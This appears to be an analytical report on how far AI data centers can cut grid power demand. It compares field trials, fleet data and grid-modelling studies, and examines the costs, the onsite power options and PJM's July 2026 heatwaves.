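In May 2025 the company tested Conductor on 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Two local utilities wanted a 25% cut in power for three hours when their demand peaked. The cluster had to ramp down and up over 15 minutes and stay below its earlier power level afterward. Colangelo and colleagues report that it met these terms on both days. In another test, modeled on a California power shortage in August 2020, it cut power by 15% and then by a further 10%. The team ran 33 experiments, each lasting three to six hours, with 212 jobs.

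The researchers used four mixes of work, in which training and fine-tuning filled between 50% and 90% of the cluster and inference filled the rest. Each job belonged to one of four flexibility tiers. The strictest tier allowed no slowdown, and the others allowed a job's average speed to fall by up to 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. No job slowed by more than its tier allowed.

That success depends on how the researchers assigned the tiers. In one mix, inference jobs that couldn't slow down occupied 14 of the cluster's 32 machines. Another 14 machines could slow by 50%, and the last four by 25%. The permitted slowdowns added up to exactly 25% of the cluster's computing, compared with between 35% and 38% in the other three mixes. The trial is good evidence that software can deliver a cut that users have already accepted, but it gives little indication of how many paying customers would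 agree to run at half speed.

The 25% also refers only to the chips' power. According to Li's figures, AI chips use about 56% of a site's power at Alibaba. At that share, cutting chip power by 25% would reduce the site's draw from the grid by only about 14%, unless the other equipment slowed down too.

The London trial followed in December 2025. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, describes a cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips that drew 130 kilowatts. EPRI is an American research institute for the power industry, National Grid runs transmission lines in England and Wales, and Nebius owns the cluster. For five days, EPRI and National Grid sent the cluster 22 requests containing more than 200 power targets, some with no warning. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* counts the targets as 200 "grid events", which makes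 the trial sound larger than it was.

The cluster met every target. When the organizers replayed the sudden August 2019 loss of two British power plants, its power use fell by 30% within 40 seconds. A surprise 40% cut took about a minute. Other cuts of 10% to 40% lasted from two to ten hours. During a 10% cut of more than ten hours, the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of their normal speed, while lower-priority jobs absorbed the cut.

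London was the more realistic test of the software. In Phoenix the researchers had measured each job's behavior in advance, whereas in London jobs started and stopped at random and Conductor had to learn how they responded. The London power readings also covered whole racks of equipment. But neither test slowed work that customers were waiting for, since the London jobs were mostly fine-tuning and real-time inference in Phoenix ran at full speed throughout.

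Both clusters were tiny. The London cluster drew about a thousandth as much power as a 100 MW data center. An operator at that larger scale would also have to adjust the cooling as thousands of chips slowed down.

### What Alibaba's records add

Li's study is a better check on Ember's 3% because it starts from jobs that Alibaba actually ran. Alibaba's published records cover 155,410 AI chips in 17 clusters over 185 days. They contain no power readings, so Li estimated an average draw of 55.8 MW from how busy the chips were.

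Li then counted the low-priority jobs, which Alibaba's system can already interrupt at short notice. Pausing all of them would have cut the fleet's power draw by 3.55 MW on average, or 6.4%. The cut a grid operator could depend on is smaller than this average. For 95% of possible starting times, the fleet could have held a cut of at least 2.51 MW for one hour, 2.32 MW for four hours or 1.95 MW for a full day.

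The four-hour cut equals 4.2% of the fleet's average draw and 3.4% of its highest draw. Ember's 3% is a share of capacity, so the 3.4% is the closer comparison. The two figures nearly match, even though Ember covers every kind of data center and Alibaba's fleet does AI work, which ought to be easier to shift.

One explanation is that Li excludes high-priority training and offline inference (queries that nobody is waiting for), because stopping them might mean saving, moving or restarting important work. These jobs used another third of the power that went to computing jobs. If Alibaba could pause them as well, the paused jobs would account for up to 30% of the fleet's total draw, though idle chips would keep using some of that power.

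In other respects the estimate is generous, because it assumes that every low-priority job stops on command and that no new job takes over the freed chips. If only half of the load responded, the four-hour cut would shrink to 1.16 MW. Li also found almost nothing to gain from holding back new jobs, since high-priority work that had already waited an hour or more averaged just 0.008 MW. That figure partly reflects how Alibaba schedules its work, and a job that started at once might still have been able to wait.

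A group of data centers can guarantee a larger share of its interruptible load than a single site can. On average, one Alibaba cluster could guarantee 38% of its usual interruptible load for four hours, while 13 clusters together could guarantee 66%, because some had work to pause when others didn't. Pooling doesn't help a local grid that depends on one data center.

### Why the estimates run from 3% to 50%

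Peer-reviewed work on small clusters gives much higher numbers than either Ember or Li. The Phoenix trial, published in *Nature Energy* in 2026, achieved a 25% cut. Li reports that Acun and colleagues measured a small system and then simulated 1,000 servers, which could offer 18% to 55% of their power as regulation reserve. Customers providing this reserve adjust their power up and down to keep the grid stable, so a site can offer a lot of it without staying at low power for hours.

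| Estimate | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ember | 3% of capacity | Load shifting at data centers worldwide in 2030 |
| Li | 4% of average draw | Low-priority jobs in one AI fleet, available for four hours 95% of the time |
| Colangelo and colleagues | 25% of chip power | Test jobs on one cluster for three hours |
| Acun and colleagues | 18% to 55% of power | Adjustments up and down in a simulation |
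| REA | About 50% of load | Modern sites, including their batteries and generators |
| BloombergNEF | 3.8 GW by 2030 | The markets it studied |

REA's 50% is compatible with Ember's 3% because it includes equipment that Ember counts as onsite power, and because it describes what the latest sites could do under better rules. REA (2026) launched its report with a call for policies that reward flexibility and speed up connections.

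BloombergNEF's estimate is close to Ember's, which comes to about 5 GW worldwide, while BloombergNEF's 3.8 GW covers only some markets.

Both totals may be too low, because Google alone has already contracted for 1 GW. *Your Flexible Load Still Has a Day Job* (Barnard, 2026) describes Google's March 2026 announcement that its agreements with five American utilities allow for cuts of that size in selected machine-learning work. That is a fifth of Ember's implied total for the whole world in 2030. But a month earlier, Google had told MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, that flexibility is finite and that operators should call on it mainly in emergencies or just before them.

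Ember's comparison with onsite power depends heavily on the estimate of how much load can be shifted. Ember's figures give onsite power five times as much relief as load shifting at the Texas campuses, which implies that the campuses could shift about 20% of their load. Li notes that grid studies often assume the same share, but at Alibaba it would be around four times what the grid could have relied on. If the Texas campuses could shift only 4%, the ratio would be 25. The true ratio probably lies between 5 and 25, because a campus that spends months training one large model may well be more flexible than Alibaba's mixed fleet.

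### What it costs to pause a chip

Even where jobs can wait, grid operators rarely pay enough to make pausing worthwhile. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $11.50 per chip per hour.

Suppose a data center that draws 70 MW agrees to cut 10 MW for three hours. In the London trial, each chip and its share of the server drew 1.35 kW. If an idle chip still uses a sixth of that, as equipment does in Takci and colleagues' model, pausing one saves about 1.13 kW, so the site would have to pause around 8,900 chips.

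cost of the pause = 8,900 chips × $11.50 × 3 hours = about $305,000

payment from the grid = 10 MW × 3 hours × $1,000 per MWh = $30,000

The assumed payment of $1,000 per MWh is generous, at many times the usual price of electricity, but it covers only a tenth of the value of the lost computing. A data center would need to be paid around $10,000 per MWh to break even.

The loss is often smaller. A site with spare chips after the peak can catch up on delayed work, so its customers lose time but the owner loses little revenue. Low-priority jobs are also worth less than the average price. Capping power can be cheaper than pausing work. If a 25% cut in power slowed the work by 10%, the break-even payment would fall to about $3,400 per MWh. That is still well above what most grids would offer, which fits Öko-Institut's conclusion that both economic and operational barriers limit data center flexibility.

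### The reward that the tech companies want

Companies that promote flexible data centers mostly accept that payments for each cut in power use are too small, and want a faster grid connection instead. On 16 September 2026, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI founded the AI Energy Management Alliance to press for this, with 18 partners including the AI company Anthropic, National Grid and several power producers, according to Stan. Varun Sivaram, the head of Emerald AI, wrote in Fortune the same day that data centers that support the communities around them should get power sooner (*Data centers can be good citizens*, 2026).

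A rough calculation supports this argument. At the same prices, a site that draws 70 MW could hold about 52,000 chips, ignoring cooling, and earn $14 million a day. If it had to cut 10 MW for 130 hours a year, the number of hours that Agora Energiewende modeled, the lost computing would cost about $13 million a year. Connecting one day sooner would bring in enough revenue to cover a year of cuts. If only a tenth of revenue were profit, the site would have to connect about nine days sooner to cover them. Accepting the cuts would be a very good deal for a developer who would otherwise wait several years to connect.

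Pausing computing may not be enough on its own to earn a faster connection. Zhou estimates that a data center in Britain could shorten its wait by 60% if it lowered its peak demand by 30%. That would cut an average wait of nine years to under four. But 30% is about ten times Ember's global figure and more than the Phoenix trial achieved, so most sites would need batteries or generators as well.

The alliance allows for that. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, explains that the alliance wants grid operators to judge a site on how fast, how long and how predictably it can respond, whatever equipment it uses, so storage and onsite generation both qualify. The alliance's case for flexibility would therefore hold even if the shiftable share were only 3%, which means that the alliance and Ember disagree less than their publicity suggests.

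A site gets the faster connection only once, but it must keep making cuts during emergencies for years afterward. Each cut costs it money and brings no new reward, so the grid operator needs a way to enforce the promise. Parker writes that the alliance wants to settle a site's obligations before it connects, which would help.

In June 2026, according to Sivaram, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told the six grid operators it oversees to accommodate large customers that agree to limit the power they draw from the grid in return for a faster connection. That same month, Trabish (2026) reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that data center companies and utilities were still looking for shared operating guidelines.

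Nvidia, Emerald AI and the data center company Digital Realty planned to open a flexible site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia before the end of 2026. This trial, more than 700 times the size of the London cluster, should show whether cooling and other equipment can adjust their power use along with the chips.

Google has also financed a 100 MW virtual power plant in the mid-Atlantic states, which coordinates many small customers and devices to relieve the grid. A household that turns down its air conditioning loses far less money per MWh than an owner of AI chips loses by running them less.

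### Can inference wait?

Ember assumes that operators can't easily pause or move inference, but no one is waiting for the results of some inference jobs, such as sorting a million documents overnight. In one of the Phoenix mixes, inference filled half of the cluster, and every job could slow by at least 10%. Alibaba's records also list offline inference as a separate type of work.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could add to the inference that can wait. Someone who gives an agent a task in the evening and wants the result by morning may not notice a three-hour pause, though a programmer who checks its work every few minutes would notice at once. Neither Emerald AI trial included agents, and Alibaba's records don't separate them from other jobs, so how much they would add is still a guess.

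Even urgent requests can move to another region. Williams and colleagues connected two Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and the other in Chicago. Each cluster had 80 Nvidia H100 chips and drew 60 kilowatts. When they capped the chips in Ashburn for three hours, about 10% of the requests moved to Chicago automatically. The average wait for the first word of an answer grew by about 0.03 seconds in Ashburn, too little for most users to notice. The wait in Chicago rose briefly, until more chips came into use.

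A benchmarking program generated the requests, although the researchers describe them as live traffic. The shift was also small, adding 3.1 kilowatts, or about 5%, to the power draw in Chicago. PJM runs the grid in both Chicago and Virginia, so moving work between them can relieve a congested line in Virginia but does almost nothing if PJM as a whole is short of power. To help with a PJM-wide shortage, the work would have to go to another grid with power to spare.

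An operator can also save power by answering a question with a smaller model. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing*, divide requests into those that need a large model, those that need a small one and those that either could answer well. In an emergency, the site sends more of the last group to small models, as far as their spare capacity allows:

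share of flexible requests that small models can take = spare capacity of the small models ÷ number of flexible requests (100% at most)

Patel and colleagues simulated a site with 10,000 H100 chips, using a week of real request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The site could cut its power by up to 16%, and it reached 90% of a target in about ten seconds. No request had to wait for the grid emergency to end. The 16% is an upper limit because it assumes that either the large model or the small one could answer every request. In practice, some questions need the large model, and users might notice if answers got worse whenever the grid was short of power.

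This method reduces the power used for inference without delaying the work or moving it to another site, so it isn't load shifting. Ember could be right that urgent inference can't wait and still underestimate how far its power can fall. If language models account for a quarter of the 87% of capacity that Ember treats as urgent, and run at the 40% utilization that REA quotes for inference, a 16% cut in their power would free about 1.4% of global capacity. Added to Ember's 3%, that would make 4.4%.

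## What is a small cut at the peak worth?

Load shifting at the two Texas campuses would lower ERCOT's projected peak by only 0.4%, but by EcoPortal's account that is 0.55 GW, about half the output of a large power station. If the cut is reliable, the grid needs that much less new capacity. A data center that can briefly cut its demand may also be able to connect years before new lines are ready. Ember measures flexibility as a share of peak demand, which doesn't show either benefit.

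Four studies of whole power systems partly support this objection. They find that flexibility in a few hours a year can make room for much more load or save hundreds of millions of euros. But in most of the studies, these benefits require data centers to cut much more in the worst hours than Ember thinks load shifting can deliver. Much of the value therefore depends on onsite power.

### A grid that is full for 100 hours

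Suppose a grid can reliably supply 20 GW. When the hours of the year are ranked by demand, demand falls steadily from 20 GW in the highest hour to 19 GW in the hundredth, and stays below 19 GW in the other 8,660. Developers want to connect data centers that draw a constant 1 GW.

The grid has enough capacity for the data centers in all but the 100 hours of highest demand. The shortfall is the full 1 GW in the worst hour, about half that in the fiftieth, and zero in the hundredth.

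energy the data centers must give up = ½ × 100 hours × 1 GW = 50 GWh

share of their annual use = 50 GWh ÷ 8,760 GWh = 0.6%

The data centers could connect without any new power plants by giving up 0.6% of their electricity, but they must draw nothing in the worst hour. If they can cut only 20% of their load, they still add 0.8 GW to the peak, which new plants have to supply.

plant avoided = new load × share of it that can leave the grid in the worst hour

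Ember's estimate is about the depth of the cut, which determines how much generating capacity it replaces. The objection to Ember is mostly about the number of hours, which determines how much the flexibility costs the data center.

### How much new load could US grids take?

Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, did this calculation at Duke University for 22 regional grids that together serve 95% of US peak load. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and added a constant new load. Whenever the total rose above the highest demand on record for that season, they cut the new load by the excess. They then looked for the largest new load that would keep these cuts within a yearly limit.

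| Energy the new load gives up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Forecasters at the time expected data centers to add at most 65 GW by 2029, which is less than even the 76 GW in the first row. At that row's limit, the Texas grid alone could take 6.5 GW, over twice the 2.7 GW of onsite relief in Ember's Texas comparison.

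Most of the cuts are partial. Giving up 0.5% of a year's electricity equals a complete shutdown of 44 hours, or an average cut of about 25% when spread over 177 hours. In the record hour, though, existing customers already use all the power the method allows, so the new load must drop to zero.

Load shifting could cover the hours that need smaller cuts. According to Norris and colleagues, 29% of the affected hours need a cut of no more than 10%, and 60% need no more than 25%. At the 0.5% limit, a site that could pause a quarter of its work would get through 106 of the 177 hours without onsite power. The other 71 hours, which are the ones grids build power plants to cover, would require generators or batteries.

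The Duke estimate includes onsite generation, shifted computing and reduced operations, so it doesn't contradict Ember. It leaves out transmission, and the researchers warn that their results are not an accurate measure of how much load could connect. But it also leaves out the reserve plants that grids keep above their record peak, which makes the estimate lower. The demand data end in 2024, and data centers that have connected since then have presumably used some of the spare capacity.

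Lost energy also grows faster than new load. Going from 98 GW to 126 GW of new load causes more lost energy than the first 98 GW did altogether. Evolved Energy Research's *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs* describes a similar effect in a model of California's grid, where data centers could also either adjust their computing or use onsite power. The first flexible sites have to cover only a few steep peaks, and emergency diesel generators are the cheapest way to do that because they cost little to buy and seldom burn fuel. Later sites have to cover more hours, which requires more expensive equipment.

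Batteries are a poor investment if they run only in rare emergencies, according to Evolved Energy Research. Batteries can pay for themselves where electricity prices vary enough throughout the year for the owner to charge when power is cheap and discharge when it is expensive. The company concludes that flexibility can get projects through today's bottleneck but can't replace building power plants and lines over the long term.

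### What an avoided power plant is worth

Agora Energiewende's *Value and enablers of data centre flexibility in Europe* (2026), written with the consultancy Deloitte, estimates the savings from avoiding new power plants. In its main scenario, data centers accept cuts in 1.5% of the year's hours in return for a flexible connection, and these cuts make 4 GW of thermal power plants unnecessary. By 2035, the cuts affect 1 TWh, or 0.6% of data center demand. They save €500 million a year, or €125 per kilowatt of plant avoided. Operators provide all the flexibility by delaying computing or moving it elsewhere.

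The savings are smaller in RMI's *The Importance of Data Center Flexibility in Southeast Asia*, which models Peninsular Malaysia in 2030 with 5 GW of data centers. If they run at a constant level, the system needs about 3 GW of new gas plants and 2 GW of solar panels. RMI compares this with two flexible cases:

| | Peak shaving | Load shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with a cut | About 400 | About 600 |
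| Average cut in data center load | 5% | 14% |
| Cut in the highest hour | Up to 29% | Up to 29% |
| Gas plant avoided or deferred | Several hundred MW | Up to 800 MW |
| System saving in 2030 | About $30 million | About $90 million |
| Saving per kilowatt of peak reduction | $26 | $75 |

RMI defines load shifting more broadly than Ember does, including onsite generation and storage as well as delayed computing. With this kind of shifting, data centers use more power at midday, and the cheapest system has 4.6 GW of new solar instead of 2 GW.

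A 29% cut would take 1.45 GW off the highest hour, but RMI's savings imply that the peak falls by only about 1.2 GW, probably because other hours become the new peak once the highest one is lower. RMI presents its results as rough orders of magnitude. Its model has no transmission limits, and the researchers set the cuts instead of using the model to find the best ones.

The two studies are easier to compare by their savings per MWh that data centers give up or move. Agora's saving is €500 per MWh. RMI's is about $300 in the peak-shaving case (5% of 5 GW for 400 hours is 100 GWh) and $210 in the load-shifting case. These savings are high compared with electricity prices, but far below the roughly $10,000 per MWh needed to pay for leaving busy chips idle. They could help pay for running a generator, or for delaying work that spare chips can finish later.

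The first few hours are worth by far the most. In a second scenario, Agora Energiewende lets operators optimize about 20% of their load over the year, for a gain of up to €1.7 billion. That uses 33 times as much energy as the main scenario for 3.4 times the benefit, or about €50 per MWh. This is good evidence for the objection, because under a measure that ignores when a cut happens, a MWh worth €500 counts the same as one worth €50.

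### Savings away from the peak

Data centers can also save money on ordinary days, and measures of peak demand don't include those savings. Senga, Wang and Knittel (2026), in *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions*, modeled Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the western US in 2030. Their model finds the cheapest combination of plants to build, retire and run over a year. In the model, data centers are flexible only in when they do their computing, which they can move up to 24 hours earlier or later at no cost.

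With the most flexibility that the model allows, costs fall in all three regions, but emissions do not:

| Region | Change in system cost | Change in carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | −5.3% | −39% |
| Mid-Atlantic | −4.6% | +4.2% |
| West | −2.8% | −1.8% |

Wind and solar supply about 54% of electricity in the Texas model. Data centers there can shift their load to windy and sunny hours, which lets coal plants retire. The Mid-Atlantic has much less wind and solar, and once data centers have used it, the cheapest remaining power when demand is low often comes from coal. The region's remaining coal plants run more steadily, and their average utilization rises from 50% to 59%.

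When Senga and colleagues assumed wind and solar cost 30% more in Texas, flexibility raised emissions there too, by up to 5%. In the Mid-Atlantic, a carbon price of $10 a ton turned the increase into a 4% fall. The effect of flexible computing on emissions therefore depends on the power plants around it.

Even the cost savings are modest compared with the expense of adding new data centers, which raises the Texas system's cost by up to 30% in the same model. The savings are probably overestimated, since the researchers assume that moving work is free and that planners know every hour's demand and weather in advance.

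It is unclear how much data center load must be able to shift. Senga and colleagues report that Texas can't save 2% if only 10% of the load can shift, and that it needs 21% to 49%, depending on how long the work can wait. But in an earlier version of the research, *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025) describe these percentages as shares of a shiftable portion that is itself only 20% of capacity. On that reading, Texas would need 4% to 10% of capacity to be shiftable. However, the equations in the same paper apply the percentage to the whole load, which supports the 21% to 49% reading.

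The difference affects the comparison with onsite power. In the MIT Climate Policy Center's 60% case, which appears to come from the same model, onsite power provides only 1.7 times as much relief as load shifting. If the 60% really means 12% of capacity, then at 80% utilization data centers could shift 15% of their load, and onsite power would provide almost 7 times as much relief.

### Do the studies need more than Ember's 3%?

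At 50% utilization, Ember's 3% of capacity is 6% of the power that data centers draw. The studies can be compared with that figure:

| Study | Where the flexibility comes from | Cut needed, as a share of power drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Norris and colleagues | Computing or onsite power | About 25% on average, 100% in the record hour |
| Agora Energiewende | Computing | About 40% on average |
| Senga and colleagues | Computing | 21% to 49% for a 2% saving in Texas, or 5% to 12% on the narrower reading |
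| RMI | Computing or onsite power | 5% or 14% on average, up to 29% in the highest hour |

Agora's 40% follows from its other results, because cuts made in only 1.5% of the hours must average 40% of data centers' load to remove 0.6% of their annual demand. That is nearly seven times what Ember estimates they can shift, and Agora's scenario relies on computing, so onsite power can't make up the difference. Of the four studies, Agora's disagrees with Ember's most clearly.

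If Ember is right, most of Agora's saving disappears. Data centers in the European model use around 167 TWh a year, an average of 19 GW. Shifting 6% of that would free 1.1 GW, enough to avoid roughly a quarter of the 4 GW of power plants. Shifting 20%, as Ember's figures imply for the Texas campuses, would free 3.8 GW and avoid nearly all of them. Agora's result is therefore plausible if Europe's data centers are about as flexible as a Texas AI campus.

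In Malaysia, a 6% shift would lower the peak by 0.3 GW, compared with about 1.2 GW in RMI's cases. At RMI's savings per kilowatt, that reduction would be worth $8 million to $22 million a year. Onsite power would have to provide the rest of the cut.

### The value of connecting earlier

For a developer, an earlier connection is worth far more than a share of the savings on power plants, because the revenue from starting a few days earlier can pay for a year of cuts. According to RMI, a delay of three to five years also ties up capital and lets interest build up on debts, which can ruin a project.

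Shifting a small amount of load can be enough to let a data center connect sooner when the shortage is local. Suppose a substation can deliver 100 MW, its existing customers use 60 MW at their peak, and a data center that would draw 50 MW wants to connect. The substation would be 10 MW short for a few hours a year. If the data center can pause 20% of its work during those hours, it can close the gap and connect without waiting for an upgrade. If it can pause only 6%, or 3 MW, it also needs a 7 MW battery or generator. A 10 MW cut is only 0.01% of the peak on a 100 GW grid, too small to show up in national figures, but it could let the developer connect years earlier.

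Such cases may be common, because the slowest and most expensive upgrades often serve only the most stressed hours, as Norris and colleagues point out, and sometimes only the moments after a line or power plant fails. When a flexible site avoids an upgrade, other customers save money, because they often pay for much of the work. Commonwealth Edison, a utility in Illinois, reported that large users had paid 8.2% of the cost of connecting them and that its general customers had paid the rest.

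A data center that stays off the grid during every regional peak might still overload the local power line at other times. Neither the Duke estimate nor Ember's can show whether this would happen.

The best direct evidence on earlier connection again combines flexible computing with onsite power. RMI describes a study by Princeton University and the software companies Camus and encoord, which found that a 500 MW data center could reach full operation years earlier. The study assumed that 25% of the load was flexible, and the grid needed to cut the site's supply for less than 0.5% of the year. The site also had storage and local generation, so the result doesn't show how much time load shifting alone would save.

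### How Ember might reply

Ember accepts part of the objection, since its study says that flexible data centers could reduce the need for new grid investment. We can only infer its reply to the rest, but it would probably say that these studies confirm its main point. Avoiding a power plant takes a deep cut in grid demand during the worst hour, which onsite power can provide and most computing cannot. The Duke and RMI results fit that reply well.

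Ember could also point out that 0.6% of peak demand is small compared with existing programs. In 2023, customers in US wholesale markets had agreed to reductions in use equal to 10.1% of peak demand on the MISO grid and 1.4% on the grid with the lowest share, according to Norris and colleagues.

The reply is weaker for individual sites. The 3% is an average over all data centers, including company server rooms that will never apply for a flexible connection. Developers of large AI campuses are the most likely to apply, and Ember's Texas figures imply that such campuses can shift about 20% of their load. That is enough for a campus whose substation is 10% short of capacity.

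## When can a grid count on onsite power?

A grid can count on onsite power if the data center normally draws from the grid, can run its own equipment for as long as the shortage lasts, and must switch to it when the grid operator calls. Events in July 2026 showed that PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, is far from having that assurance. During record heat, PJM obtained federal permission to move data centers onto their backup generators and came close to using it, but did not. Three weeks later, about 3.8 GW of data centers switched to backup without an order, when PJM wanted them to stay connected.

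Ember attaches a similar condition to its findings: the benefits of onsite power depend on what companies build and how governments regulate it.

### How fast each type starts and how long it lasts

These are typical values for equipment of the size that data centers use:

| Type | Start time | Running time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup batteries | Instant | 5 to 15 minutes | Very little stored energy |
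| Longer-duration batteries | Under a minute | 2 to 8 hours | Stored energy, time to recharge |
| Diesel generators | 10 seconds to a minute | Several days on full tanks | Air pollution permits |
| Gas engines | 2 to 10 minutes | As long as gas arrives | Pipeline supply, permits |
| Gas turbines | 5 to 30 minutes, more for large plants | As long as gas arrives | Pipeline supply, permits, hot weather |
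| Solar panels with storage | Under a minute from the battery | Daylight plus the battery's hours | Weather, land |

Backup batteries that can run a 100 MW load for ten minutes hold about 17 MWh. That would supply less than 6 MW over a three-hour emergency, and using it would leave the site unprotected against a blackout. These batteries are better at correcting imbalances that last seconds or minutes. Microsoft's data center in Dublin sells the grid this kind of fast response, according to Energy Systems Catapult's *Data centres as energy flexibility assets*.

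Longer-duration batteries can power a whole site. Energy Systems Catapult reports that Verrus, a data center company, has demonstrated a system that cuts a site's grid draw by up to 100% within a minute of receiving a signal.

The law limits the use of diesel generators more than fuel does. A site with the recommended 72 hours' worth of fuel would burn 11% of it in an eight-hour emergency. US federal rules have long let emergency engines run freely in a blackout, but they allow only 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, and owners may use up to 50 of those hours for other purposes. Emissions rules are the most challenging part of using diesel generators to relieve the grid, according to Cummins' *Addressing Constrained Grids With Onsite Generation* (2025). Cummins makes such generators, so it has little reason to exaggerate the obstacle.

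Some permits also restrict when generators can run based on the state of the grid. North American grid operators declare energy emergencies at three levels. At level 1, they have committed every available plant and are worried about their reserves. At level 2, they can no longer meet expected demand without emergency measures. At level 3, they are cutting off customers or are about to. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) describes a class of PJM customers whose permits let them run their onsite generators only at level 2.

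On 2 July, PJM declared level 2 at 5 p.m. The quickest of these generators were due to start at 5:30 and those entitled to two hours' notice at 7:00, but demand peaked at 5:55. At 5:36, PJM called for immediate cuts around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia, which shortened the delay there. Elsewhere, a generator entitled to two hours' notice could still start an hour after the peak, even if its engine can start in ten seconds.

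Gas engines and turbines can run for days if the pipeline keeps delivering. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, gas deliveries often failed while power plants were failing too. Turbines also produce less power in hot air. *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) reports that plants totaling 18.4 GW, about 10% of capacity, were out of service at PJM's peak on 2 July.

Solar panels help on a hot afternoon, but their output fades in the evening, when the grid still needs power. Dajewski's figures imply that wind and solar supplied 13.7 GW when PJM's demand peaked. As the sun went down after that peak, the load left for all other plants rose from 149.0 GW to 153.5 GW. A battery can store solar power for the evening, but only if the panels have charged it. Hanson reports in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* that smoke from Canadian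 wildfires cut solar output in parts of the Midwest and the East Coast for three days in mid-July. The smoke also reduced demand by cooling the mid-Atlantic, but a site that relied on its own panels would still have had less power to offer.

### A 400 MWh battery in an eight-hour emergency

Ignoring losses, a 400 MWh battery can run a 100 MW load for half of an eight-hour emergency:

running time = 400 MWh ÷ 100 MW = 4 hours

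Eight hours is a realistic test because PJM called on its first groups of customers from 1:30 to 9:30 p.m. on 2 July. If the battery had carried the whole site from the start, it would have run out at 5:30, and the site would have gone back to drawing 100 MW from the grid 25 minutes before the day's highest demand.

The owner could have used the same energy in other ways:

| Plan | Relief, 1:30 to 5:30 p.m. | Relief, 5:30 to 9:30 p.m. |
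|---|---|---|
| Full power from the start | 100 MW | 0 MW |
| Half power throughout | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Full power from 5:30 | 0 MW | 100 MW |

Waiting until 5:30 to start the battery helps the grid most at the peak, but it requires predicting the worst hours. PJM is better placed to do that than the owner of one data center, and it forecast the 2 July peak well. A contract that lets PJM choose the four hours would therefore be worth more than one that starts the battery at the first call.

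The site would need 800 MWh to stay off the grid for all eight hours. It could get the missing 400 MWh from a second battery of the same size or from 50 MW of engines. If it also paused 20% of its computing, 30 MW of engines would be enough.

A battery is harder to count on the next day because it has to recharge overnight. On 3 July, PJM's calls began at noon and ran until 9 p.m., which left 14.5 hours to recharge. A site that uses all of a 100 MW connection for computing couldn't recharge from the grid. With a 130 MW connection, the same site could take in 435 MWh overnight, nearly a full charge after losses. A developer who sizes the connection to the computing load alone may therefore have a battery that works for only the first day of a heatwave.

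### The baseline problem

Relief in an emergency is a difference between two amounts:

relief on call = what the site would have drawn from the grid − what it draws during the emergency

Suppose three data centers each use 100 MW. The first buys all its power from the grid and keeps 100 MW of engines idle. The second runs 60 MW of engines every day and buys the rest. The third runs entirely on its own engines.

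| Site | Usual grid draw | Draw in an emergency | Relief on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle engines for the whole load | 100 MW | 0 MW | 100 MW |
| 60 MW of engines, always running | 40 MW | 40 MW | 0 MW |
| Engines for the whole load, always running | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |

A data center that always runs on its own engines adds nothing to the grid's peak demand, but it has no idle engines to start when the grid needs an extra 100 MW. As more new data centers routinely generate their own power, they will strain the grid less but offer little help when a power plant elsewhere breaks down.

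Even the promise to add nothing to the peak depends on the engines working. Suppose the self-supplied site has ten engines of 10 MW each and keeps a grid connection in case one fails. If each engine has a 10% chance of being out of service, like PJM's plants on 2 July, all ten will be working only 35% of the time, so in most emergencies the site would need at least 10 MW from the grid. With three spare engines, it could cover its whole load 97% of the time. These figures assume the engines fail independently, but a broken gas pipeline would stop all of them at once.

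Grid operators also have to estimate what a site would otherwise have drawn, usually from recent days with similar weather. This is easier for a data center than for a factory because a data center's load is flat. But a site could still collect a payment for running engines it had already planned to run that afternoon, for instance because electricity was expensive.

### The July 2026 heatwaves

Demand in PJM peaked at 162.7 GW on 2 July, during the first heatwave. PJM estimates that demand would have reached 168.2 GW, an all-time record, without customers' cuts. E&E News' *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* also credits the paid cuts with keeping demand below the 2006 record of about 165 GW.

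Press coverage has mixed up three measures that PJM took:

| Measure | Amount | Data centers' part |
|---|---|---|
| Paid demand response | About 6.1 GW on 2 July and 5.0 GW on 3 July | Around 5% of those enrolled |
| Order to run backup generators | None | PJM issued two warnings but no order |
| Permit waiver for power plants | About 3.25 GW of plants | None |

In demand response, PJM pays customers in advance to draw less power from the grid when it asks. The table shows the amounts that the companies managing these customers expected to deliver. Baker puts the deadlines for actual meter readings between late August and mid-September.

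Data centers supplied little of it. They make up around 5% of those enrolled, according to Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center*. If they also account for 5% of the promised power, they provided about 0.3 GW on 2 July, or 0.2% of PJM's peak. Their share could be larger, since a data center is bigger than most customers.

At least some of that relief came from diesel. Business Insider describes dark smoke above a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn, Virginia, on 3 July, and the company confirmed that it had turned on its generators for PJM's program. PJM's totals combine relief from diesel generators, factories that stopped work, and offices that turned down their air conditioning, so they don't show how much diesel data centers burned.

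PJM had prepared to move far more load onto onsite power. *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (Bryson, 2026) asked the Energy Department on 27 June to let PJM direct large customers onto their backup generators as a last resort. The request covered sites with a peak load of at least 50 MW at one connection point. The department approved it on 30 June.

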